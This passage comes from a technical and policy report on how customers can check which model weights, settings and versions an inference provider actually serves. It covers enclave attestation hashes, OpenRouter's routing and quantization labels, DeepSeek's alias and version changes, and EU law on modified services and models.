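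    mpk: "7e41…"
  - name: "draft"
    repo: "example/small-draft@20fa…"
    mpk: "c88d…"
containers:
  - name: "inference"
    image: "example/vllm@sha256:91d3…"
    command: [
      "--model", "/tinfoil/mpk/mpk-7e41…",
      "--served-model-name", "gpt-oss-120b",
      "--max-model-len", "131072",
      "--max-num-seqs", "128",
      "--speculative-config",
      '{"model": "/tinfoil/mpk/mpk-c88d…", "num_speculative_tokens": 4}'
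    ]
```

The first line fixes the version of the operating system image. Each "repo" line gives a commit, one exact state of a Hugging Face repository, and each "mpk" line begins with the root hash of the files at that commit. The "image" line fixes the serving engine. The remaining lines are launch options.

| Change | New hash? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The provider swaps the weights for another 4-bit conversion | Yes | The root hash changes |
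| It adds an option that rounds the KV cache to 8 bits | Yes | The launch options change |
| It edits the tokenizer or the chat template | Yes | They are in the same package as the weights |
| It cuts the maximum context to 32,768 tokens | Yes | The launch options change |
| It installs a different draft model | Yes | The draft model has its own root hash |
| It updates vLLM | Yes | The image digest changes |
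| It moves the server to another type of GPU | No | The manifest gives only the number of GPUs |
| The server processes a request in a larger batch | No | The manifest sets only the upper limit, 128 |
| The customer changes the temperature or reasoning effort | No | These settings arrive with the request |
| A router sends some requests to another server | No | The router is outside this enclave |

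The type of GPU matters because the serving engine may select different kernels for different chips. On NVIDIA's Blackwell chips, recent versions of vLLM automatically select a particular kernel for gpt-oss's 4-bit experts, apparently with activations rounded to 8 bits. The recommended setup for the older Hopper chips omits the options for this kernel. The same manifest can therefore produce slightly different probabilities on the two chips. An operator can prevent this by specifying the kernel and activation format in the launch options, so that the hash covers them too.

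A hash of the weights and software also doesn't determine the maximum context if the operator uses vLLM's option to fit the window to the available memory. The prompt can also change while the chat template file stays the same. For example, Llama 3.2's template inserts the current date by default, so the model receives a different prompt each day.

The hash protects default settings better. If the default reasoning effort is in the template or the engine, a provider can't lower it without changing the hash. The provider could still put a machine in front of the enclave that adds a lower setting to each request. Tinfoil's customers can rule out an unmeasured machine like this, because their software encrypts each request to a key from a verified enclave.

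Tinfoil's router also runs in an enclave. Its program contains a fixed list that links each model name to a repository of manifests, so changing the list changes the router's measurement. But the router accepts the latest release in each repository. If Tinfoil published a new manifest with different weights, a customer who checked only the router's measurement would see no change. The release would appear in a public log, and customers can also read the measurement that the router currently expects for each model. A customer who wants fixed weights has to save that measurement and compare it with later ones.

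### When the hash is too strict

A hash changes as much when the provider corrects a spelling mistake as when it replaces the model. Because Tinfoil hashes the whole manifest, adding a comment or checking the server's health every 60 seconds instead of every 30 changes the hash. A vLLM update that only changes a log message does too. The root hash of the weights also depends on Modelwrap's rules for laying out files, so if Tinfoil packs the same release under a newer version of the rules, the root hash changes even though the weights don't.

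Modelwrap may also hash files that the server never uses. The weights of gpt-oss-120b take up about 62 gigabytes at 4.25 bits each, but the image is three times that size, probably because it includes the same weights in other formats. Hugging Face's *gpt-oss-120b*, a copy of OpenAI's repository under another owner's name, has folders called "metal" and "original" beside the main files, and these probably hold the other versions. Fixing a file in either folder would change the root hash, even if vLLM never loads that folder. The latest commit in this copy updated only the README, and a provider that moved to it would also need a new manifest.

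Strict checks can interrupt a service. *Is private inference real yet?*, a public registry that tests attested services daily, describes a client called hermes that connects to NEAR AI only if the service's compose hash has been approved. When NEAR AI changes its software, hermes stops connecting until someone reviews and approves the new hash.

That may be worth the trouble, because engine updates can cause problems. In 2025, an old version of vLLM made Azure's gpt-oss endpoint ignore the reasoning-effort setting. A customer can reduce false alarms by comparing manifests line by line. If the root hash is the same and only the engine's digest is new, the weights haven't changed, and a short test of the engine may be enough.

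### When the hash is right and the name is wrong

Suppose a provider rounds Google's 16-bit Gemma 4 31B to 4 bits, packs the result with Modelwrap and sells it as "gemma-4-31b". The enclave is genuine, dm-verity confirms every block, and the customer's software reports success. But the hash is of the provider's 4-bit file, not Google's release. The "--served-model-name" option accepts any text, so including it in the manifest proves only which name the operator chose.

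*Is private inference real yet?* reports that on May 5, 2026, hermes requested DeepSeek-V3.1 from NEAR AI and the service silently substituted Qwen3.5-122B-A10B. Comparing the requested name with the name in the attestation evidence revealed the substitution. The registry gives no cause. NEAR AI may have redirected the name after retiring the older model, since its error messages mention aliases and it had stopped offering another DeepSeek model. A customer who checked only that the reply came from a genuine enclave would have missed the change.

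According to the registry, NEAR AI's gateway accepted any Intel enclave with up-to-date security, whatever software ran inside, because its list of permitted compose hashes was unset.

The registry found a different weakness in the servers running models that Phala hosted and sold through a service called RedPill. In May 2026 these servers started from a development version of the operating system, and a script covered by the hash let the operator log in. The hash correctly identified this software, but an operator who can log in can change things after startup. The programs that customers use to check Phala's attestations may not catch this, because Phala's own kit does not check whether the operating system is a development or production version. Phala recommends a separate tool for that.

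Tinfoil did better in the registry's manual audit, which found that the operator could not use the attested settings to interfere with prompts. However, the registry's automated test failed to verify any of Tinfoil's listed models. This may be partly because Tinfoil restricts outside connections to its model servers, which also means that outsiders can't always repeat the check directly.

### Who can vouch for the name

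For an open model, anyone can check the link between the manifest and the published files by downloading the same commit, running Modelwrap with the same layout rules and comparing the root hashes. A match proves that the enclave has the files from that repository, but not that the repository belongs to the model's maker. For that, most customers rely on the Hugging Face account name. The copy of gpt-oss-120b under another owner's name may well be exact, but only OpenAI can confirm that it is OpenAI's model.

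A maker can do this more formally by signing its files. Tinfoil mentions Sigstore's tools for signing weights. C2PA is an industry group that sets standards for recording where digital files come from, and its *Guidance for Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* suggests a signed record for each file of a large model. A signature would connect the maker's name to the hash, and attestation would connect the hash to the running server.

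Quantized conversions need another link. Tinfoil's *Chat models* gives the source of the weights behind each name it sells.

| Name in Tinfoil's API | Weights | Who published these files |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b | 4-bit experts | OpenAI |
| kimi-k3-1-pro | 4-bit | Moonshot AI |
| deepseek-v4-1-flash | 4-bit experts, 8-bit attention | DeepSeek |
| gemma4-31b | 16-bit | Google |
| glm-5-3 | 4-bit experts | Inferact, from Z.AI's model |
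| llama3-3-70b | 8-bit | Red Hat, from Meta's model |

The makers of the first four models published the exact files, so a quantized release from OpenAI, Moonshot AI or DeepSeek is in effect an approved conversion. Other companies quantized the weights of GLM-5.3 and Llama 3.3 70B, and Tinfoil cites no approval from Z.AI or Meta. Tinfoil discloses this, but a customer who sees only "llama3-3-70b" and a successful check could reasonably assume that the hash covers Meta's own files.

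Red Hat can vouch for its quantized file and Meta for the original, but neither hash shows that one file came from the other, because rounding discards information. To confirm the connection, an auditor would have to repeat the conversion with the same program, settings and sample text, which works only if the conversion is reproducible to the last bit. Otherwise, someone has to test the converted model and state that it performs closely enough to the original. Model makers could settle many such questions by publishing a signed list of the conversions they accept.

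Closed models are harder to verify because outsiders can't compute the hash. Cai and colleagues propose treating a model's name as an alias for a hash. If the attested hash for a name never changes, customers know they are getting the same weights as before, though not which weights those are. This would have let customers check the suspicion in 2025 that Anthropic swapped in quantized models during the day. Customers of an unofficial reseller would also need the developer to publish the hash, since the reseller could consistently attest a different model.

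Cohere, for example, publishes the expected measurements for each software version of its own service as signed releases, which also appear in a public log. For servers with AMD processors, the customer's computer compares the server's measurements with the published ones and does not connect if they differ.

### What confidential hardware costs

Cai and colleagues measured the cost by running Llama 3 8B in vLLM on one H100 GPU, with and without the protected mode.

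| Measurement | Requests at once | Ordinary | Protected | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wait for the first token | 1 | 65 ms | 71 ms | 9% longer |
| Wait for the first token | 64 | 68 ms | 79 ms | 16% longer |
| Tokens per second | 1 | 117 | 99 | 15% fewer |
| Tokens per second | 64 | 971 | 943 | 3% fewer |

They consider the last row the most important to providers, who serve many customers at once and charge by the token. But total output rose only about eightfold when simultaneous requests increased from 1 to 64. Batching usually gives a small model a much larger gain, so something other than the GPU may have limited the test and hidden part of the overhead. The test also used a single GPU, while the largest open models need several that constantly exchange data.

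Checking the weights with dm-verity slows the server only while it loads them into the GPU's memory. Tinfoil found that reading a model from a fast disk took about 80 percent longer with dm-verity, and expects a newer version of Linux to speed up these reads by roughly 35 percent. Tinfoil also has to pack each model and compute its root hash once per release, which took four minutes for gpt-oss-120b and 13 for the 554-gigabyte Kimi K2.

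## Labels, pinned versions and contracts: what providers promise

A customer with no attestation to check has to rely on what the provider promises. The promise may be a precision label on a marketplace, a version in the model's name, a notice of changes or a contract clause.

### How OpenRouter picks a host

OpenRouter sells access to many companies' servers through one address. When several hosts offer the model a customer has named, OpenRouter chooses a host for each request. According to OpenRouter's *Models & Routing*, it first prefers hosts that have had no significant outage in the last 30 seconds. It then picks at random among the cheapest of these, with odds that fall with the square of the price. If host h charges c_h, its share of the requests is

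w_h = (1/c_h²) / Σ_j (1/c_j²)

where the sum runs over the candidates. Three hosts that charge $1, $2 and $3 per million tokens would get 73, 18 and 8 percent of the requests.

This rule favours anything that lets a host charge less. If two hosts offer a model, and one quantizes it and charges half as much, the quantized copy answers four requests in five unless the customer changes the defaults.

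OpenRouter customers can list the hosts they accept, exclude others or set the order in which hosts are tried. They can come closest to a fixed deployment by naming one host and turning off the backups, but that makes the service less reliable. OpenRouter's page for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reports 99.74 percent availability over one day with rerouting and 97.53 percent without it, or about 4 and 36 minutes of failures respectively.

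OpenRouter also sends requests that use tools only to hosts that support tools, and requests that set a maximum reply length only to hosts that allow replies that long. It may send a request to a host that doesn't support all of the request's other settings unless the customer turns on a separate option.

A customer can also list several models in order of preference. If the prompt is too long for the first model, or a moderation filter blocks it, OpenRouter tries the next one. This is substitution too, but the customer has asked for it, and the response names the model that answered. The customer pays that model's price.

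### What a quantization label leaves out

OpenRouter's customers can filter hosts by number format. Pydantic, whose software connects Python programs to language models, lists nine values for the filter: int4, int8, fp4, fp6, fp8, fp16, bf16, fp32 and "unknown". OpenRouter's *Provider Routing* warns that quantized models may do worse on some prompts, but a customer who sets no filter can get any of these formats.

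A single precision value per host doesn't identify the conversion method, which matters because two 4-bit copies of a model can differ greatly in which requests they refuse. It also can't give separate formats for the weights, the activations and the KV cache.

A precision filter can exclude the original model. A contributor to Roo Code, a coding assistant, proposed a checkbox that rules out FP4, FP6 and INT4 hosts, because low-precision copies had been garbling Chinese, Japanese and Korean text. But Moonshot AI released Kimi K2 Thinking in INT4, so the checkbox would rule out a host that served Moonshot's own files and labelled them correctly. A host that unpacked the same weights into bf16 could pass the filter without being any more accurate.

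Labels can also be false. The operator of Glama, another gateway, has alleged that third-party hosts made false claims about quantization, and says Glama delisted them for it. Hosts have a motive to overstate precision, because some customers filter by it. But this is one operator's allegation, and outsiders would struggle to confirm it from replies alone, because text-based tests miss most 8-bit copies.

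OpenRouter also tests how hosts perform. Its Exacto mode sends requests to the host with the most accurate tool calls, its Balanced mode weighs price and speed, and its Nitro mode picks the fastest host. Its page for GPT-5.6 Sol gives each host's scores on GPQA Diamond and TAU-Bench, a test of agents that use tools to help customers.

| Host of GPT-5.6 Sol | TAU-Bench | GPQA Diamond |
|---|---|---|
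| Azure (EU) | 80.0% | 90.6% |
| Azure | 77.3% | not listed |
| OpenAI | 74.0% | 91.4% |
| Azure (US) | 74.0% | 92.1% |
| Amazon Bedrock (US) | 70.4% | 92.3% |

These gaps are weak evidence of real differences. A single run of GPQA Diamond's 198 questions has a standard error of about 2 points at this level, which is more than the gap between the best and worst hosts. The TAU-Bench scores span nearly 10 points, but if each host had attempted 150 tasks, chance alone would put about 8 points between the best and worst of five identical hosts. Routing by measured tool use is more valuable for open models, where a fault like the one that stopped most of Kimi K2's tool calls on vLLM would stand out.

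### Snapshots, aliases and fingerprints

When a customer buys directly from a developer, most of what the developer promises is in the model's name. A dated snapshot name, such as OpenAI's gpt-4o-2024-08-06, should refer to the same model until the developer retires it. The developer can point an alias, such as chat-latest, to a different model at any time. With a snapshot, the developer roughly promises to keep serving the same files, but not to produce bit-identical outputs, because it can still change kernels, chips and batching.

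Some APIs also return a backend fingerprint, a short string representing the provider's current server configuration. OpenAI introduced one in November 2023 together with a seed setting. It told customers that replies would mostly be identical if the seed, the request and the fingerprint all matched. Customers can tell from a new fingerprint that something has changed, but not what. Because the provider assigns the string, outsiders can't recompute it as they could a hash of published weights.

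The Chinese company DeepSeek used the alias deepseek-chat for six successive models in thirteen months, according to its *Change Log* (2026).

| From | Model behind deepseek-chat |
|---|---|
| March 24, 2025 | V3-0324 |
| August 21, 2025 | V3.1, thinking off |
| September 22, 2025 | V3.1-Terminus, thinking off |
| September 29, 2025 | V3.2-Exp, thinking off |
| December 1, 2025 | V3.2, thinking off |
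| April 24, 2026 | V4-Flash, thinking off |

A test result for "deepseek-chat" means little without a date, because the model behind that name changes. The March 2025 change raised the score on AIME from 39.6 to 59.4, and V3.1-Terminus lasted only a week.

This history also suggests an innocent explanation for some results in Zhang and colleagues' audit of unofficial resellers, which ran from September to December 2025. One reseller's DeepSeek-Chat matched V3-0324, the model that the official name had referred to until August, so the reseller may have kept an old version. Since August 21, the official DeepSeek-Chat and DeepSeek-Reasoner had shared one set of weights, with thinking off for Chat and on for Reasoner. The two resellers whose DeepSeek-Reasoner matched DeepSeek-Chat may therefore have served the right weights with thinking off, which would also explain why one of them scored 39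 points too low on competition mathematics.

A version number in a model's name doesn't necessarily fix the weights. On July 31, 2026, DeepSeek kept the name deepseek-v4-flash but replaced the preview behind it with a version of the same size and architecture that had gone through new post-training, the later stage of training that shapes how a model behaves. When DeepSeek (2026) replaced the V4 Pro preview in August, it again told customers that the names were unchanged. TechNode's *DeepSeek V4 Pro API Update Adds Responses API Support* (2026) reports that the documentation listed the version separately as DeepSeek-V4-Pro-0813. Willison's *DeepSeek V4 Pro 0813 (on OpenRouter)* (2026) linked to the OpenRouter marketplace because DeepSeek had no obvious announcement page.

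DeepSeek's October 17 update changed the model's weights but kept the architecture, configuration, tokenizer and prompt encoding of the September release, according to vLLM's *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash*. By DeepSeek's figures, the new weights raised the score on Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of command-line work, from 31.2 to 42.3. DeepSeek published the new weights under a new name, so anyone who runs the model privately can keep the older version. Its API customers, however, got the new weights under the old name and at the old price, according to *DeepSeek V4.1 Flash Pricing* (2026), a blog post by Yotta Labs, which sells access to models.

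One name can also lead to different models at different companies. In September, DeepSeek began sending requests for deepseek-v4-flash to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture and almost twice as many weights. CloudBase, a cloud platform, instead told its V4 Flash customers to move to the July version of V4 Flash by September 27, and said it would switch anyone who hadn't.

### DeepSeek's plan for V4 Pro

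DeepSeek planned to do the same with its most expensive model, V4 Pro. On September 9, 2026, it said that once V4.1 Flash was out, it would send all V4 Pro requests to that model and charge its lower price. DeepSeek (2026) announced the release the next day and scheduled the switch for 04:00 UTC on September 14. The switch was to last until V4.1 Pro launched, but DeepSeek gave no date for that launch. On September 11 it dropped the plan. The Chinese business news outlet 第一财经, in *DeepSeek：9月14日后将继续提供V4 Pro的API调用服务* (2026), attributes the reversal to user demand and says that V4 Pro's billing would stay the same.

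The table compares the two models as of September. The prices come from IT之家's *DeepSeek将继续提供V4 Pro API调用服务* (2026), and the sizes and scores from Yotta Labs, which took the scores from DeepSeek.

| | V4 Pro | V4.1 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | 1.6 trillion | 552 billion |
| Peak price per million input tokens, not cached | 9 yuan | 2 yuan |
| Peak price per million output tokens | 27 yuan | 8 yuan |
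| DeepSWE v1.1, coding | 62.7 | 74.2 |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1, command-line work | 87.9 | 90.6 |
| GPQA Diamond, science questions | 92.4 | 90.9 |
| Humanity's Last Exam without tools, expert questions | 42.7 | 36.8 |

DeepSeek justified the switch by task performance, telling customers in an email that V4.1 Flash had "comprehensively surpassed V4 Pro across all key metrics" (reproduced in lionkor, 2026, *DeepSeek v4 Pro discontinuation (email)*). DeepSeek's own scores don't fully support this. V4.1 Flash was clearly better at coding, but it was 6 points worse on Humanity's Last Exam, which has more than 2,000 questions, so the gap is unlikely to be due to chance. A company that used V4 Pro to answer expert questions without tools had good reason to expect worse answers after the switch.

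The AI Downside's *DeepSeek Is Retiring V4 Pro and Routing You to Flash* (2026), a blog post from before the reversal, reports developers' objections. One had checked a workflow on the old model and did not want to start testing a new one in production. Another, who makes educational software, said that every model change alters how closely the system follows safety instructions and so requires a new safety review. Both would have had to repeat their checks even if the new model were better.

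The post also gives DeepSeek credit for announcing the switch and cutting the price. A request with 10,000 new input tokens and 1,000 output tokens would have cost 0.028 yuan at peak times instead of 0.117. DeepSeek's plan was honest compared with an unofficial reseller's hidden swap, although the new model would have failed all four standards of sameness.

But the notice was very short. The first message came a day before the planned release, and the later one allowed four more days. V4 Pro's weights are public, so a customer who needed it could have looked for another host, but would have had to test that host's deployment in the same few days. An error message would have been less convenient than a redirect but safer for customers who missed the notice, because their software would have stopped instead of continuing with an untested model.

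### Contracts and consumer law

In the terms that came with its September price change, DeepSeek told users that continuing to use the service meant accepting the new billing, and that anyone who objected could stop and ask for a refund. A company whose software calls the API automatically would therefore have accepted the terms without anyone deciding to. A refund also doesn't cover the work of testing a replacement.

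Private customers in the EU have stronger rights under a 2019 directive on digital content and services. If a provider changes a continuing service beyond what is needed to keep it in line with the contract, it must have a valid reason that the contract allows for, explain the change clearly and charge nothing extra for it. If the change harms the customer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the customer can end the contract free of charge within 30 days, unless the provider lets them keep the unchanged service at no extra charge.

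Anthropic's decision to lower Claude Code's default effort in March 2026 looks fairly safe under these rules, because it told users and they could switch back. OpenAI's unannounced effort experiment on GPT-5.6 Sol looks more open to challenge, though a subscriber would have to show more than a minor loss. The directive protects only people who buy for purposes outside their work, which excludes most API customers and many programmers. A false precision label would be a simpler case, since EU law also forbids traders to mislead consumers about a product's main characteristics.

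### The AI Act's test for a modified model

The EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model to document it and, if the model is among the most powerful, to manage its risks. Another company that modifies the model can become the provider of the modified version. Under the indicative threshold in the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines, this happens if the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the company can't find out or estimate the original's training compute, the threshold is a third of 10^23 operations, or a third of 10^25 for a model that the Act classes as a systemic risk.

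Quantization uses far less compute than this threshold. Training a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens takes about six operations per weight per token, or 6.3 × 10^24 in all, so the threshold is a third of that, 2.1 × 10^24. A quantization method such as GPTQ might run 260,000 tokens of sample text through the model at about two operations per weight per token, or roughly 4 × 10^16 operations. Even if the rest of the conversion took ten times as much, the total would be about one five-millionth of the threshold. Yet Kadadekar found that some 4-bit copies refused far fewer harmful requests than the originals.

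Changing the chat template, shortening the context window or lowering the effort setting involves no training, so the compute threshold doesn't cover these changes. The threshold is a reasonable way to avoid imposing a developer's duties on every company that adapts a model, but it was not designed to show customers whether two endpoints behave alike.

The guidelines treat a developer's own updates differently, counting a model as the same one whatever its developer does to it after the main pre-training run. By that rule, the July version of V4 Flash is the same model as the preview it replaced, although its weights are different. V4.1 Flash, which DeepSeek pre-trained with new methods on a new architecture, would be a new model. But redirecting V4 Flash customers to V4.1 Flash modifies neither model, so the test for modifications does not apply.
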